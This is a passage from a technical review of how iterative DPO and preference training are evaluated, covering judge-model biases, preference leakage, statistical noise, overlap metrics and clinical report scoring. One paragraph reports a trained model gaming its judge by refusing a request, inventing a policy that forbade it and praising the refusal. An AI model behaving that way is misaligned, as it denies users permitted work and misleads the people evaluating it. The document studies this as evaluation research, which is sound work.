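A longer answer can also be better because it contains more, and the regression may remove that advantage along with the bias. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared both kinds of win rate with human judgements of GPT-4's answers under different instructions.

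| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human win rate | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Give detail | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Improve quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw rate was closer to the human one every time. So the correction seems to work well for ranking many different models, but less well for comparing one model before and after it changes how much it writes, as happens between two rounds. The correction can also hide a real or apparent gain. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) suggests it as the likely reason a model trained with DPO on GPT-4o's labels scored poorly, since its answers were about 200 characters longer than a comparison model's. If papers report the raw rate, the controlled rate and the average length, readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the correction.

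### What judge models reward

Surface features other than length can also sway a judge. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked judge models to rate answers for style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and to give an overall verdict. Across the models under test, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations alone don't prove that style drives the verdict, because a judge that favours an answer may rate it higher on every criterion.

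Their second experiment is better evidence. They took one model's answers, altered them and had a judge score them again. Reversing or changing one important fact in each answer cut the score by 13%. Compressing the answers cut it by 63%, and a sarcastic tone cut it by 96%. These changes differ in extent, since the sarcasm ran through the whole answer and the error affected one fact. Still, few people would say that getting a central fact wrong makes an answer only 13% less valuable.

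Feuer and colleagues also compared models before and after a single stage of DPO. In one case, the judge's score rose from 18.0 to 40.8 while accuracy on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6% to 21.8%.

Those judges date from 2023 and 2024. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five comparable or somewhat newer ones, all well behind the best models of late 2026. In some test pairs, the two answers had identical content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown, the simple code for headings, bullets and bold type. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference. Length pairs are scored the same way, and a positive score means the judge favoured the padded version.

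| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two annotators also judged 30 of the pairs, to check whether people find markdown easier to read. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, against 73% to 97% for four of the five judges. Length bias is less uniform than the older literature suggests, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter text. All five judges usually recognised when a short answer had been cut off.

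Stronger judges do better, but they still have biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on a set of difficult pairs. It reports that when the two answers swapped places, the weakest judge changed its verdict on 32% of the pairs and the best judges changed theirs on 12% to 15%. Careful evaluations therefore run each comparison in both orders.

A judge can also be fairly accurate without checking facts if the better answer is usually the more informative one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested this with questions about images. When the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, the judges were right more than 65% of the time. After the researchers rebalanced the data to raise that share to half, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing.

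The benchmark in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers further biases, including those towards answers with citations, whether or not they are correct, and towards confident wording. A bias towards confident wording would matter a good deal in medicine, where "pneumonia" and "possible pneumonia" can lead to different treatment.

### When the labeller also grades the result

These biases do more damage when they affect both training and testing. If a judge that overrates bullet points labels the training pairs, the model learns to write bullet points. If the same judge then grades the result, it gives a higher score, which shows that the model has learned the judge's preferences but not that its writing has improved.

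The average reward-model score is often not an independent measure of improvement, because the reward model that scores each round has often also chosen its training pairs. The score takes little compute and is useful for spotting a training run that has failed to learn anything. Only differences between scores matter, so two separately trained reward models can give the same text quite different scores. Averages from different rounds are therefore comparable only if one frozen reward model scores them all.

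Researchers can correct these scores for length too. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates how much length contributes to a score and subtracts that amount. This improved 33 reward models' results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by an average of 3.11 points. But *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that a correction fitted across all prompts can leave the link between length and score intact among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers iterative DPO picks its pairs from.

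Using a different judge helps less if the two models are related. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each write training data for a copy of the same small model, then had both judge the two "students" against each other. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student. If one judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the first judge's rate is 20% above it.

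Leakage averaged 23.6% when the students imitated text written by the judges. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were different models from the same series as the models that wrote the text, and to 2.8% when they were more distantly related. With DPO, where GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled pairs of answers from other models, it was 5.2%. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiment had only one stage of DPO, and a labeller's preferences could accumulate if it were used for several rounds.

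The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, so the bias doesn't require deliberate favouritism. A small classifier told the students apart 82% of the time, and rewriting the answers in a neutral style cut the leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Even an unrelated judge can give bad text high scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models against one judge and tested them with a stronger one. In many runs the training score reached its maximum while the stronger judge's score fell. In others both scores rose, and the researchers read the outputs to find out why. One model had learned to refuse the request, invent a policy that forbade it and add a note praising the refusal. This strategy also scored highly on a public benchmark that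 used a third judge.

A panel of judges improves accuracy less when the judges tend to make the same errors. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that the errors are far from independent. In its formula for the effect, a correlation of 0.5 between judges would reduce that 94% to 82%. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) averages the scores of three leading models from different companies, but acknowledges that all three may still share biases.

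### How large does a difference have to be?

Suppose a model wins 42% of 805 independent prompts. The standard error, the typical distance between this figure and the one that an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.42\times 0.58}{805}} \approx 0.017$$

or 1.7 percentage points. A change of 0.2 points between rounds amounts to fewer than two prompts out of 805, and shows nothing.

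If each round had its own prompts, the standard error of the difference between two rounds would be 2.5 points. Rounds normally share their prompts, and their results are correlated because a hard prompt is hard for both. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 1.1 points. Detecting a 0.2-point change would require a standard error of 0.1, which would take nearly 100,000 prompts. AlpacaEval averages probabilities instead of counting wins, which reduces the noise somewhat, and the length correction changes it again, but neither makes a 0.2-point change detectable. In a comparison of judging methods on 400 shared prompts, Soumik put the smallest detectable difference at 4 to 5 points.

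This calculation covers only the variation that comes from which prompts are in the test. A second training run with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different model, and few papers repeat all their rounds to measure the difference. Adding more prompts doesn't reduce this variation between runs or a judge's bias.

Reporting the best round after seeing all the results creates a further error. If five rounds are equally good and each is measured with an independent standard error of 1.7 points, the highest result will on average be about 2 points above the truth. The excess is 1.5 points with three rounds and 2.7 with ten. Using the same prompts in every round reduces it by making the errors correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, the excess for five rounds is about 0.9 points.

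The same effect can make scores appear to decline when the model has not got worse, because the rounds after a lucky peak tend to score lower. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, REBEL's drop of less than one point after round three is small enough to be explained this way. Choosing the best round on one set of prompts and reporting its result on another set avoids the problem.

### Overlap scores and perplexity

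Overlap scores need no judge, because they compare a text with a reference that a person wrote. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, BLEU mainly as a share of the generated text and ROUGE as a share of the reference. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so synonyms can match. All three scores will be low if a model leaves out most of the expected content or drifts off the subject.

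Metrics based on shared words are poor at catching small changes that reverse the meaning. Suppose the reference is "No pleural effusion was detected", which means there is no fluid around the lungs. "Pleural effusion was detected" states the opposite but gets an F1 score of 0.89, where F1 balances the share of each sentence's words that appear in the other. "There is no fluid around the lungs" is correct but scores 0.17.

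*Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023) checked such scores against the preferences of ten physicians, who compared GPT-4's summaries with ones by human experts. BERTScore and MEDCON, which counts shared medical concepts, correlated best with the physicians' ratings of correctness. BLEU correlated best with completeness and worst with conciseness. But even the better correlations were only about 0.2. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, physicians would prefer the summary with the higher overlap score in about 57% of pairs. The correlations may be low partly because the human summary in each comparison was also the reference for scoring. The physicians preferred GPT-4's version in 36% of cases and the human one in 19%, but overlap scores penalise differences from the reference even when they are improvements.

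Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 4 if it gives every token 0.25. A sharp rise in perplexity on held-out human text can indicate that preference training has damaged the model's general language ability. Low perplexity on generated text shows only that the text is predictable. In a 200-token report, replacing a correct "left", with a probability of 0.5, with a wrong "right", with 0.4, raises perplexity by only about 0.1% if the other probabilities stay the same. If training only makes a model more likely to produce the outputs it already favoured, the perplexity of its text will fall whatever the quality. Dubois and colleagues mention perplexity and length as features that have distorted earlier automatic measures of quality.

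### Fluency and usefulness in clinical text

Whether preference training makes clinical writing more useful or only more fluent depends on how each term is defined. Here, fluency means readability (the first row below), and usefulness covers the remaining rows.

| Property | What to check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Grammar, repetition, unfinished sentences, stray symbols | The same sentence appears twice |
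| Accuracy | Whether statements agree with the record | "Left" for "right" |
| Omissions | Relevant facts that the text leaves out | No mention of a drug allergy |
| Unsupported statements | Claims with no basis in the record | A normal result for a test that nobody ordered |
| Fitness for use | Whether the text does its job for its reader | A discharge letter without a follow-up plan |
| Editing needed | Changes or minutes before a clinician will sign | A history that needs rewriting |

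Evaluations have to report omissions and unsupported statements together, because a model can improve on either at the expense of the other. Suppose a case has 20 relevant facts. A note that states ten of them and nothing else contains no unsupported statements but omits half the facts. A longer note might cover 18 and invent seven. Editing time is also an imperfect measure. If a clinician overlooks a well-written error, they don't correct it, and the note appears to need less work.

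Readability and clinical accuracy can move in opposite directions. In *Revisiting LLM Adaptation for 3D CT Report Generation*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) compared several systems that write reports from chest CT scans. None of the systems used DPO. Two clinicians rated 100 randomly chosen reports from a baseline and two new versions, without knowing which system wrote each one. They used separate five-point scales for clinical accuracy and for technical and linguistic quality.

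The best new version scored 9.8% higher than the baseline on clinical accuracy, but the baseline scored higher on language. The clinicians noticed that the baseline often described the scan as normal whatever the patient had. These reports read well because they used stock phrases. A single overall rating would have combined accuracy and language, and a hurried reader might have picked the baseline. Because the study had only two raters, it is better evidence that the two scores can favour different versions than of how often they do.

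The automatic scores in the same paper disagree in a similar way. On a second set of scans, one version had an average BLEU of 0.098 and another only 0.058. The order was reversed on the GREEN score, which counts clinical findings:

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{clinically significant errors}}$$

GREEN reached 0.157 for the first version and 0.236 for the second. BERTScore hardly moved, at 0.851 and 0.866.

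Counting findings is closer to what a clinician needs than counting words, but a person or a model has to decide which findings match. Models used as judges also need checking, because they can easily flag a document for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) therefore grades judges on the reasons they give.

An example from Sharma and colleagues shows how counting matches and errors can mislead. The radiologist's report describes a calcified plaque at the top of the right lung, with old scarring beside it. One generated report mentions scarring at the top of both lungs. GREEN counted this as a false finding and gave the report eight matches and three errors, for a score of 0.73. The other describes the lungs as normal, missing both the plaque and the scarring, but it scored 0.86, with 12 matches and two errors. Nearly all of its matches were statements that something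 was normal or absent.

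## How much does each round add, and is it the rounds or the extra data?

In most experiments on general writing, the first round of DPO on new outputs produces the largest gain, and by the third round the gain can be too small to measure. Repetition itself may not cause these gains, because later rounds usually also add new prompts, more preference pairs and more training steps, any of which could improve a model without another round.

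### Three rounds, four methods

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, ran DPO and three rival methods for three rounds each. Every run started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 of them, and each round used a different share. The model wrote five outputs per prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and GPT-4 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0. These are the length-controlled win rates:

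| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.0% | 42.2% | 42.4% |
| XPO | 33.4% | 41.0% | 41.3% | 42.4% |
| SimPO | 33.4% | 38.9% | 41.2% | 42.0% |
| POWER-DL | 33.4% | 41.4% | 43.5% | 46.6% |

XPO adds a term to the DPO loss to encourage exploration, and SimPO removes the reference model. POWER-DL, the paper's own method, also removes the reference model, and it weakens the label on a pair when there is little support for it in the data.

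DPO gained 6.6 points in the first round, 2.1 in the second and 0.2 in the third, which is far too small to count as a change. Gains in Kim and colleagues' DPO run shrank less sharply, and its third round still added 2.2 points. The slowdown also depends on the test. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts, Rashidinejad and Tian's DPO model went from 23.0% to 31.6%, 37.8% and 38.8%, so its second round still added 6.2 points.

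POWER-DL gained 3.1 points in round three. If results from successive rounds have a correlation of 0.8, that gain is nearly three standard errors, so it probably isn't just luck with the test prompts. POWER-DL also rose on Arena-Hard in that round, from 39.8% to 42.1%. It used the same prompts and the same kind of labels as DPO, so further gains from them were still possible when DPO plateaued. DPO was held back by its loss or by how well the settings suited that loss. But the paper gives only one result per method and round, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the gap.

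### Models that grade themselves

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is a much-cited early study of a model, built on Llama 2 70B, that graded its own outputs out of five. The first of the paper's three iterations is SFT on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading, so only the other two are rounds of DPO. For each round, a separate fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training then wrote four outputs per prompt and graded each one three times.

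| Stage | New pairs | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) | Accuracy as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | none | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| DPO round 1 | 3,964 | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| DPO round 2 | 6,942 | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, rose by about five points each round. But the second round used 75% more preference pairs than the first, and the outputs grew nearly two thirds longer, while the win rate was not corrected for length. We can't tell from these figures whether a second round of the same size as the first would have added as much.

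Yuan and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the models directly on 256 prompts. Counting a tie as half a win, the first DPO round beat the SFT model it started from 72% of the time, and the second round beat the first 68% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those results imply that the second round would beat the starting model 84% of the time. As a close check, the paper compares the final model with a plain SFT model that had tied with the starting one, and the final model won 76% of the time. That is a large improvement, but smaller than the round-by-round results imply.

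Human judgements showed the same trend. When the researchers themselves compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, the lead over the SFT baseline grew with each round. But the models also seem to have lost some knowledge. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, fell from 35.5% to 33.1% and then 31.9%, and accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell similarly.

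The method is attractive because the judge might improve along with the writer. It did, but only by three percentage points over two rounds, whereas the grading examples in the SFT stage had added nearly 14. Meta-Rewarding, a follow-up from 2024, tries to fix this weakness. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that when a judge stops improving, so does its feedback, and the model can learn to exploit it. In Meta-Rewarding, one model writes outputs, judges them, and then judges the judgements. DPO trains the writing and the judging together. This makes the cause of any gain harder to isolate, because each round changes the writer, the labels it learns from and the skill that produces the labels.

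### Up to six rounds

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) describe a longer run in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers called activations, and they trained a second model to reconstruct a short text from one such list. Unlike most writing tasks, this one has a known source to check every output against.

Training began with SFT on the source texts, followed by up to six rounds of DPO. In each round, the model wrote eight reconstructions per text. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, used only the reconstruction to answer one question about the text's gist and one about a detail, then graded the answers against the source. The reward combined these grades with a score for matching names and numbers. The table gives the average of the gist and detail scores on 1,560 test texts, where 1 is perfect.

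| Activation from | Text written by | SFT | Round 1 | Best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.458 | 0.511 | 0.608 (round 4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.624 (round 4) |
| Mistral Small 24B | Mistral Small 24B | 0.473 | 0.523 | 0.587 (round 4) |
| Mistral Small 24B | Qwen3 4B | 0.411 | 0.503 | 0.638 (round 5) |
| Mistral Small 24B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.325 | 0.410 | 0.520 (round 5) |

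The first round added between 0.05 and 0.09. Each later round, up to the best one, added between 0.02 and 0.05 on average. The gains shrank but went on for longer than in the experiments on general writing, and together the later rounds added more than the first. Zhao and colleagues picked the best round using validation texts that were separate from the test texts.

Meanwhile the writing became more repetitive. Zhao and colleagues called an output repetitive if at least half of its four-token sequences were repeats. For Qwen3 4B reading Llama's activations, the share of such outputs rose from 1.5% after SFT to 11% after one round and 37% after four. For Mistral reading its own activations, it reached 56%. A reader would notice this at once, but repetition doesn't lower the question-answering score as long as the facts are somewhere in the text.

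Qwen3-32B supplied both the rewards and the main test scores, so part of the gain could come from the trained model learning to suit that judge. Two smaller tests are more independent, and their results are mixed. GPT-4.1 mini graded reconstructions of 250 harmful requests, a kind of text outside the training data, and the score for capturing the request's intent rose from 0.64 after SFT to 0.77 after four rounds. On 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, the score for the main complaint rose from 0.38 to 0.51. But the share with the patient's age correct to within two years fell from 49% to 27%, and the share with the correct sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same score an answering model got on sex without any text.

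Four rounds improved the gist of the clinical text but destroyed basic facts in it. Zhao and colleagues suggest this happened because the rewards rarely depended on age or sex.

### Old pairs against new outputs

After one stage of DPO, a developer can continue training on newly generated outputs or reuse the existing pairs. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared these options in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, using two models that had already been through DPO. Every run had two further rounds of 300 training steps, with about 9,600 pairs in each round.

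The paper's own method, DICE, generates 16 new outputs per prompt and labels them with the model's implicit reward, minus a penalty for length. It then mixes in some of the old pairs. The alternatives either kept training on the old pairs or generated new outputs and prompted the model to grade them. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training data | Zephyr 7B, round 1 | Zephyr 7B, round 2 | Llama 3 8B, round 1 | Llama 3 8B, round 2 |
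|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pairs, same reference | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| Old pairs, updated reference | 13.4% | 4.6% | 22.3% | 22.5% |
| New outputs, prompted grades | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| New outputs, DICE | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

Zephyr started with a win rate of 12.7% and Llama with 18.2%. DICE added 6 to 7 points in its first round and about 2 in its second. More training on the old pairs raised Llama's win rate a little but cut Zephyr's to less than half its starting value. Resetting the reference model made little difference to either model by the second round. More training on the same pairs therefore can't explain DICE's gains.

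But new outputs seem to help only if the labels on them are good enough. With prompted grades, Llama did no better than it had on the old pairs, and Zephyr got worse in round two. Chen and colleagues suspect that whole-number grades from 0 to 5 are too coarse to separate good outputs. Even the implicit reward depended on the length penalty. With no old pairs in the mix, Zephyr's first round reached 18.9% with the penalty but only 13.3% without it, the same as training on old pairs.

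On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own outputs, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 70% of the time, against 62% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found that the implicit reward loses more accuracy on unfamiliar text than a separate reward model does. The results may differ because here the implicit reward was judging text from its own model. Chen and colleagues' AlpacaEval 2.0 results call for some caution, because they chose beta for each method by its score on that same benchmark.

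In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of the outputs from that of the labels more cleanly, within a single round. They trained Mistral 7B Instruct on 60,000 pairs of outputs that other models had written for UltraFeedback. Replacing GPT-4's labels with those of PairRM, a small reward model that compares two outputs at a time, raised the length-controlled win rate only from 20.4% to 20.8%. Replacing the outputs with Mistral's own, still labelled by PairRM, raised it to 23.7%. The raw win rate rose far more, from 16.4% to 25.2%, because the model also began to write longer answers.

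These results are good evidence for using on-policy data, but they don't yet show that several rounds are worthwhile, since a model can write 60,000 new outputs in one go.

### The same amount of data in more rounds

Shen and colleagues separated the effect of rounds from that of extra data by dividing the same total number of preference pairs into different numbers of rounds. Training with more, smaller rounds reached a higher peak and was more stable. Shrinking the rounds further brought only marginal improvements, and the researchers settled on 20,000 pairs per round.

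This rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that later rounds help because they add data, but it doesn't show which part of the loop is responsible. With more rounds, the outputs come from a more recent version of the model, but the reference model is also updated more often, which permits a larger total change. The new prompts also change, because the current model writes them. The learning rate differs too, because it rises and falls once per round. Shen and colleagues credit the updates to the generator and the reference together. The runs also showed that repeated training makes the growth in output length worse.

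A similar comparison using Rashidinejad and Tian's results gives a different answer. Besides the three-round runs, they trained the same starting model for one round on all the prompts at once.

| Method | AlpacaEval, three rounds | AlpacaEval, one round | Arena-Hard, three rounds | Arena-Hard, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.4% | 44.2% | 38.8% | 38.4% |
| SimPO | 42.0% | 43.2% | 32.6% | 26.8% |
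| POWER-DL | 46.6% | 49.0% | 42.1% | 41.5% |

On length-corrected AlpacaEval, one large round beat three small ones for every method. On Arena-Hard, three rounds were better for SimPO and made almost no difference for the other two methods. One round of DPO gained 6.6 points on AlpacaEval with a third of the prompts and 10.8 with all of them. So for DPO in this set-up, extra data alone was enough to account for the whole improvement.

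The comparison is not controlled. The researchers let the one-round runs make up to three passes over the data and kept the best number, but they don't say whether they did the same for the three-round runs. The difference from Shen and colleagues' results could also come from the models. Llama 3 8B Instruct started at 33.4%, well above anything Shen and colleagues' Mistral reached in a single round, and a stronger starting model may already write outputs good enough to learn from. This would fit the theory that resampling helps most when the starting model rarely produces the best outputs.

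In a third comparison, by Yang and colleagues, three rounds on 10,000 prompts each ended ahead of one round on all 30,000. But in each of the three rounds they trained only on the half of the pairs with the closest implicit rewards, and they credit this selection for the lead. When they picked the pairs at random instead, the win rate rose for the first one or two rounds and then fell. This suggests that the choice of pairs matters more than the number of rounds.

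### Where to spend a labelling budget

If people have to label the pairs, a developer has to decide how many to pay for in each round. Early labels improve the model that writes all the later outputs, but later labels are for text closer to what the finished model will write.

Yang and colleagues tested three ways of splitting 30,000 prompts across three rounds, using PairRM instead of human labellers. They measured the final model's win rate against GPT-4's answers, once with PairRM as the judge and once with GPT-4.

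| Prompts in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | PairRM as judge | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.6% | 13.1% |
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |

All three runs used the same number of prompts and rounds, and differed only in when the labels were collected. Yang and colleagues recommend collecting more of the labels at the start. The evidence for this is weak, because the even split did best with one judge and the front-loaded split with the other, and the two differed by less than half a point each time. Leaving most of the labels until the end scored lowest with both judges, but its largest deficit, 1.4 points, is only about two standard errors if the runs' results have a correlation of 0.8. A developer could reasonably split the labels evenly across rounds.

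The experiment also can't test one reason to save labels for later, which is that human labellers, unlike PairRM, can notice a new fault in the model's writing and start penalising it.

### Could the chosen outputs do the job alone?

Each round gives the model a new set of its own best outputs. The benefit may come entirely from imitating these, with the rejected outputs adding nothing. If so, a developer could replace DPO with repeated SFT on selected outputs, which is simpler.

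Zhao and colleagues compared DPO with SFT over one round, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that read its own activations. They trained one version with DPO on preference pairs and another with SFT on the chosen outputs from the same pairs.

| Training | Gist | Detail | Names and numbers | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 | 0.8% |
| SFT on chosen outputs | 0.257 | 0.344 | 0.245 | 0.6% |
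| DPO on pairs | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 | 4.6% |

Imitating the chosen outputs barely changed the gist and detail scores, while DPO raised them by 0.08 and 0.07. Zhao and colleagues repeated the DPO run with five random seeds, and the gain varied by only about 0.01. Both methods used the same chosen outputs, so the improvement came from contrasting them with the rejected ones. Yuan and colleagues found the same in their self-rewarding experiments, where adding only good examples did not help but adding pairs of chosen and rejected outputs did.

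SFT was slightly better than DPO on names and numbers and didn't increase repetition. It could therefore be the better choice for a discharge letter, where a wrong dose matters more than a missed theme. The control covers only one round, so it doesn't show whether repeated SFT would eventually match DPO.

### From rounds to continuous training

With short enough rounds, iterative DPO becomes online training, in which the model writes new outputs after every update. Published versions use much longer rounds. Shen and colleagues made about 78 updates per round (20,000 pairs in batches of 256), and Chen and colleagues made 300.

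Chen and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Guo and colleagues in which DPO on fixed pairs soon overfitted, while a version with feedback on the model's current outputs was more stable and performed much better. These results favour online training over a single offline stage, but they don't compare online training with several rounds. Shen and colleagues' ablation is better evidence of how much the delay in refreshing outputs matters, because making the rounds smaller had almost stopped helping well before each round was a single batch. If that holds for other models, a few medium-sized rounds capture most of the benefit.

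Rounds are also easier to run. Generating text and updating a model make different demands on hardware, and Shen and colleagues note that switching between them often needs more complicated software. A large judge model can grade a whole round's outputs in one batch, which Yuan and colleagues describe as less demanding than calling it throughout a PPO run. With human labellers, rounds are almost the only practical option, because waiting for a person's judgement after every update would take too long.

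### How many rounds do people run?

Large developers have collected preferences in repeated batches for years. Yang and colleagues mention Anthropic's Claude models and Meta's Llama 2, which were both trained with RLHF on human comparisons that arrived in weekly batches. Llama 3 went through six rounds with DPO. Those accounts date from 2022 to 2024, and the models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so they are poor evidence of what leading developers do now. Researchers still use DPO rounds for small, specialised models, as Zhao and colleagues' 2026 experiments show.

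Few published studies run more than three rounds. Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds of DPO and said the limits of repeated training were not yet understood. Rashidinejad and Tian stopped at three, as did Yang and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues in their DPO run. Chen and colleagues report two rounds but say they saw no continuous improvement beyond three. Pang and colleagues ran four on maths problems with known answers. Zhao and colleagues allowed up to six but ended a run early once the gains on validation texts became small. Stopping early is a sensible way to save computing time, but it also means that few published runs continue long enough to show whether the text would have stayed at its peak or begun to get worse.

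## Why does the training signal weaken in later rounds?

Gains can shrink from round to round even if every label is right. As a model improves, its best and worst outputs become more alike, so comparing them provides less training signal. The chosen outputs may stop being much better than what the model already writes. DPO can also lower its loss by making both outputs in a pair less likely, which moves probability to text that nobody has compared. A remedy for one of these problems may make another worse.

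### When the best and worst outputs grow alike

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method on Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds. GPT-4o-mini scored the chosen and rejected outputs in each round, and the gap between their scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The model's internal activations for the two outputs also became more similar.

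The DPO gradient shows why similarity matters. Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $m$ is the margin between the implicit rewards. The two terms in the brackets are the changes that would make the chosen and the rejected output more likely. If the network processes both texts in nearly the same way, the two terms nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that their difference is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations. The factor in front can't explain a decline across rounds if each round resets the reference model, because it then starts at $\beta/2$ every time.

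The gap could have shrunk ninefold because the outputs converged, or because the model got worse at telling its good outputs from its bad ones, since it picked the pairs using its own grades and GPT-4o-mini only scored them afterwards. The growing similarity is better evidence of convergence because it doesn't directly depend on any judge's score.

The remedy in the paper is to take rejected outputs from the past and chosen outputs from the future:

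1. The current model and the original SFT model each write seven outputs per prompt, and the current model grades all 14.
2. The current model's best output becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-graded of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more outputs. If the best of these gets a higher grade than the chosen output, it takes its place.
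4. The current model, not the temporary one, trains on the upgraded pairs.

Because each round involves two training runs, the researchers compared two rounds of this method with four ordinary ones. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 8.7% | 13.3% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
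| With past rejected outputs | 8.7% | 14.4% | 21.0% | 24.8% | 25.7% |
| With past rejected and future chosen outputs | 8.7% | 20.5% | 27.9% | not run | not run |

(Another table in the paper gives 24.1% instead of 20.5% for the full method's first round.)

Most of the benefit came from the old rejected outputs, but the gains still shrank when they were used. The four rounds added 5.6, 6.6, 3.8 and 1.0 points, and the last gain is too small to distinguish from chance. So the loss of contrast seems to explain why ordinary self-rewarding ended at a lower level, but not why the gains shrank.

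The full method also beat ordinary self-rewarding on other models, by 12.5 points on Qwen 2.5 7B but only 3.1 on Llama 3.1 70B. These figures compare each method's best round, which if anything favours ordinary self-rewarding, since its best round was chosen from four.

A wider score gap between chosen and rejected outputs isn't always better, though. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, generated 200 outputs per prompt with Llama 3 8B Instruct, scored them with a reward model, and took chosen outputs from two standard deviations above the average score. The trained model's win rate was 34.6% when the rejected outputs came from one standard deviation above the average, and 48.2% when they came from two below. The higher rate was about three points above the result from the usual pairing of best and worst outputs. The most extreme pairs gave the lowest training loss,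 which suggests that the model overfitted to them.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that results improved as the average quality gap between paired outputs grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The experiment used 21 datasets that paired outputs from larger and smaller Qwen models, with GPT-4o grading the outputs out of five. If the same holds across rounds, a shrinking gap would not affect results at first but would eventually make them worse.

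Some researchers deliberately narrow the quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, found that Mistral 7B gave about 80% of its own outputs the same grade, four out of five. They therefore dropped the grading and asked the model to write one answer that would score 10 out of 10 and another that would score lower. They raised the lower target from 3 to 5 to 9 over three rounds because they expected a model to stop learning from easy comparisons. Their best model reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.5%, but that result comes from the whole method and doesn't isolate the effect of narrowing the gap.

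Saturation can also occur when people supply the labels. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025), a study of speech synthesis, people labelled 200 new pairs per round, and listeners' ratings peaked in the second round. The researchers hypothesise that the gaps between the paired samples had narrowed.

### How far the chosen outputs limit the result

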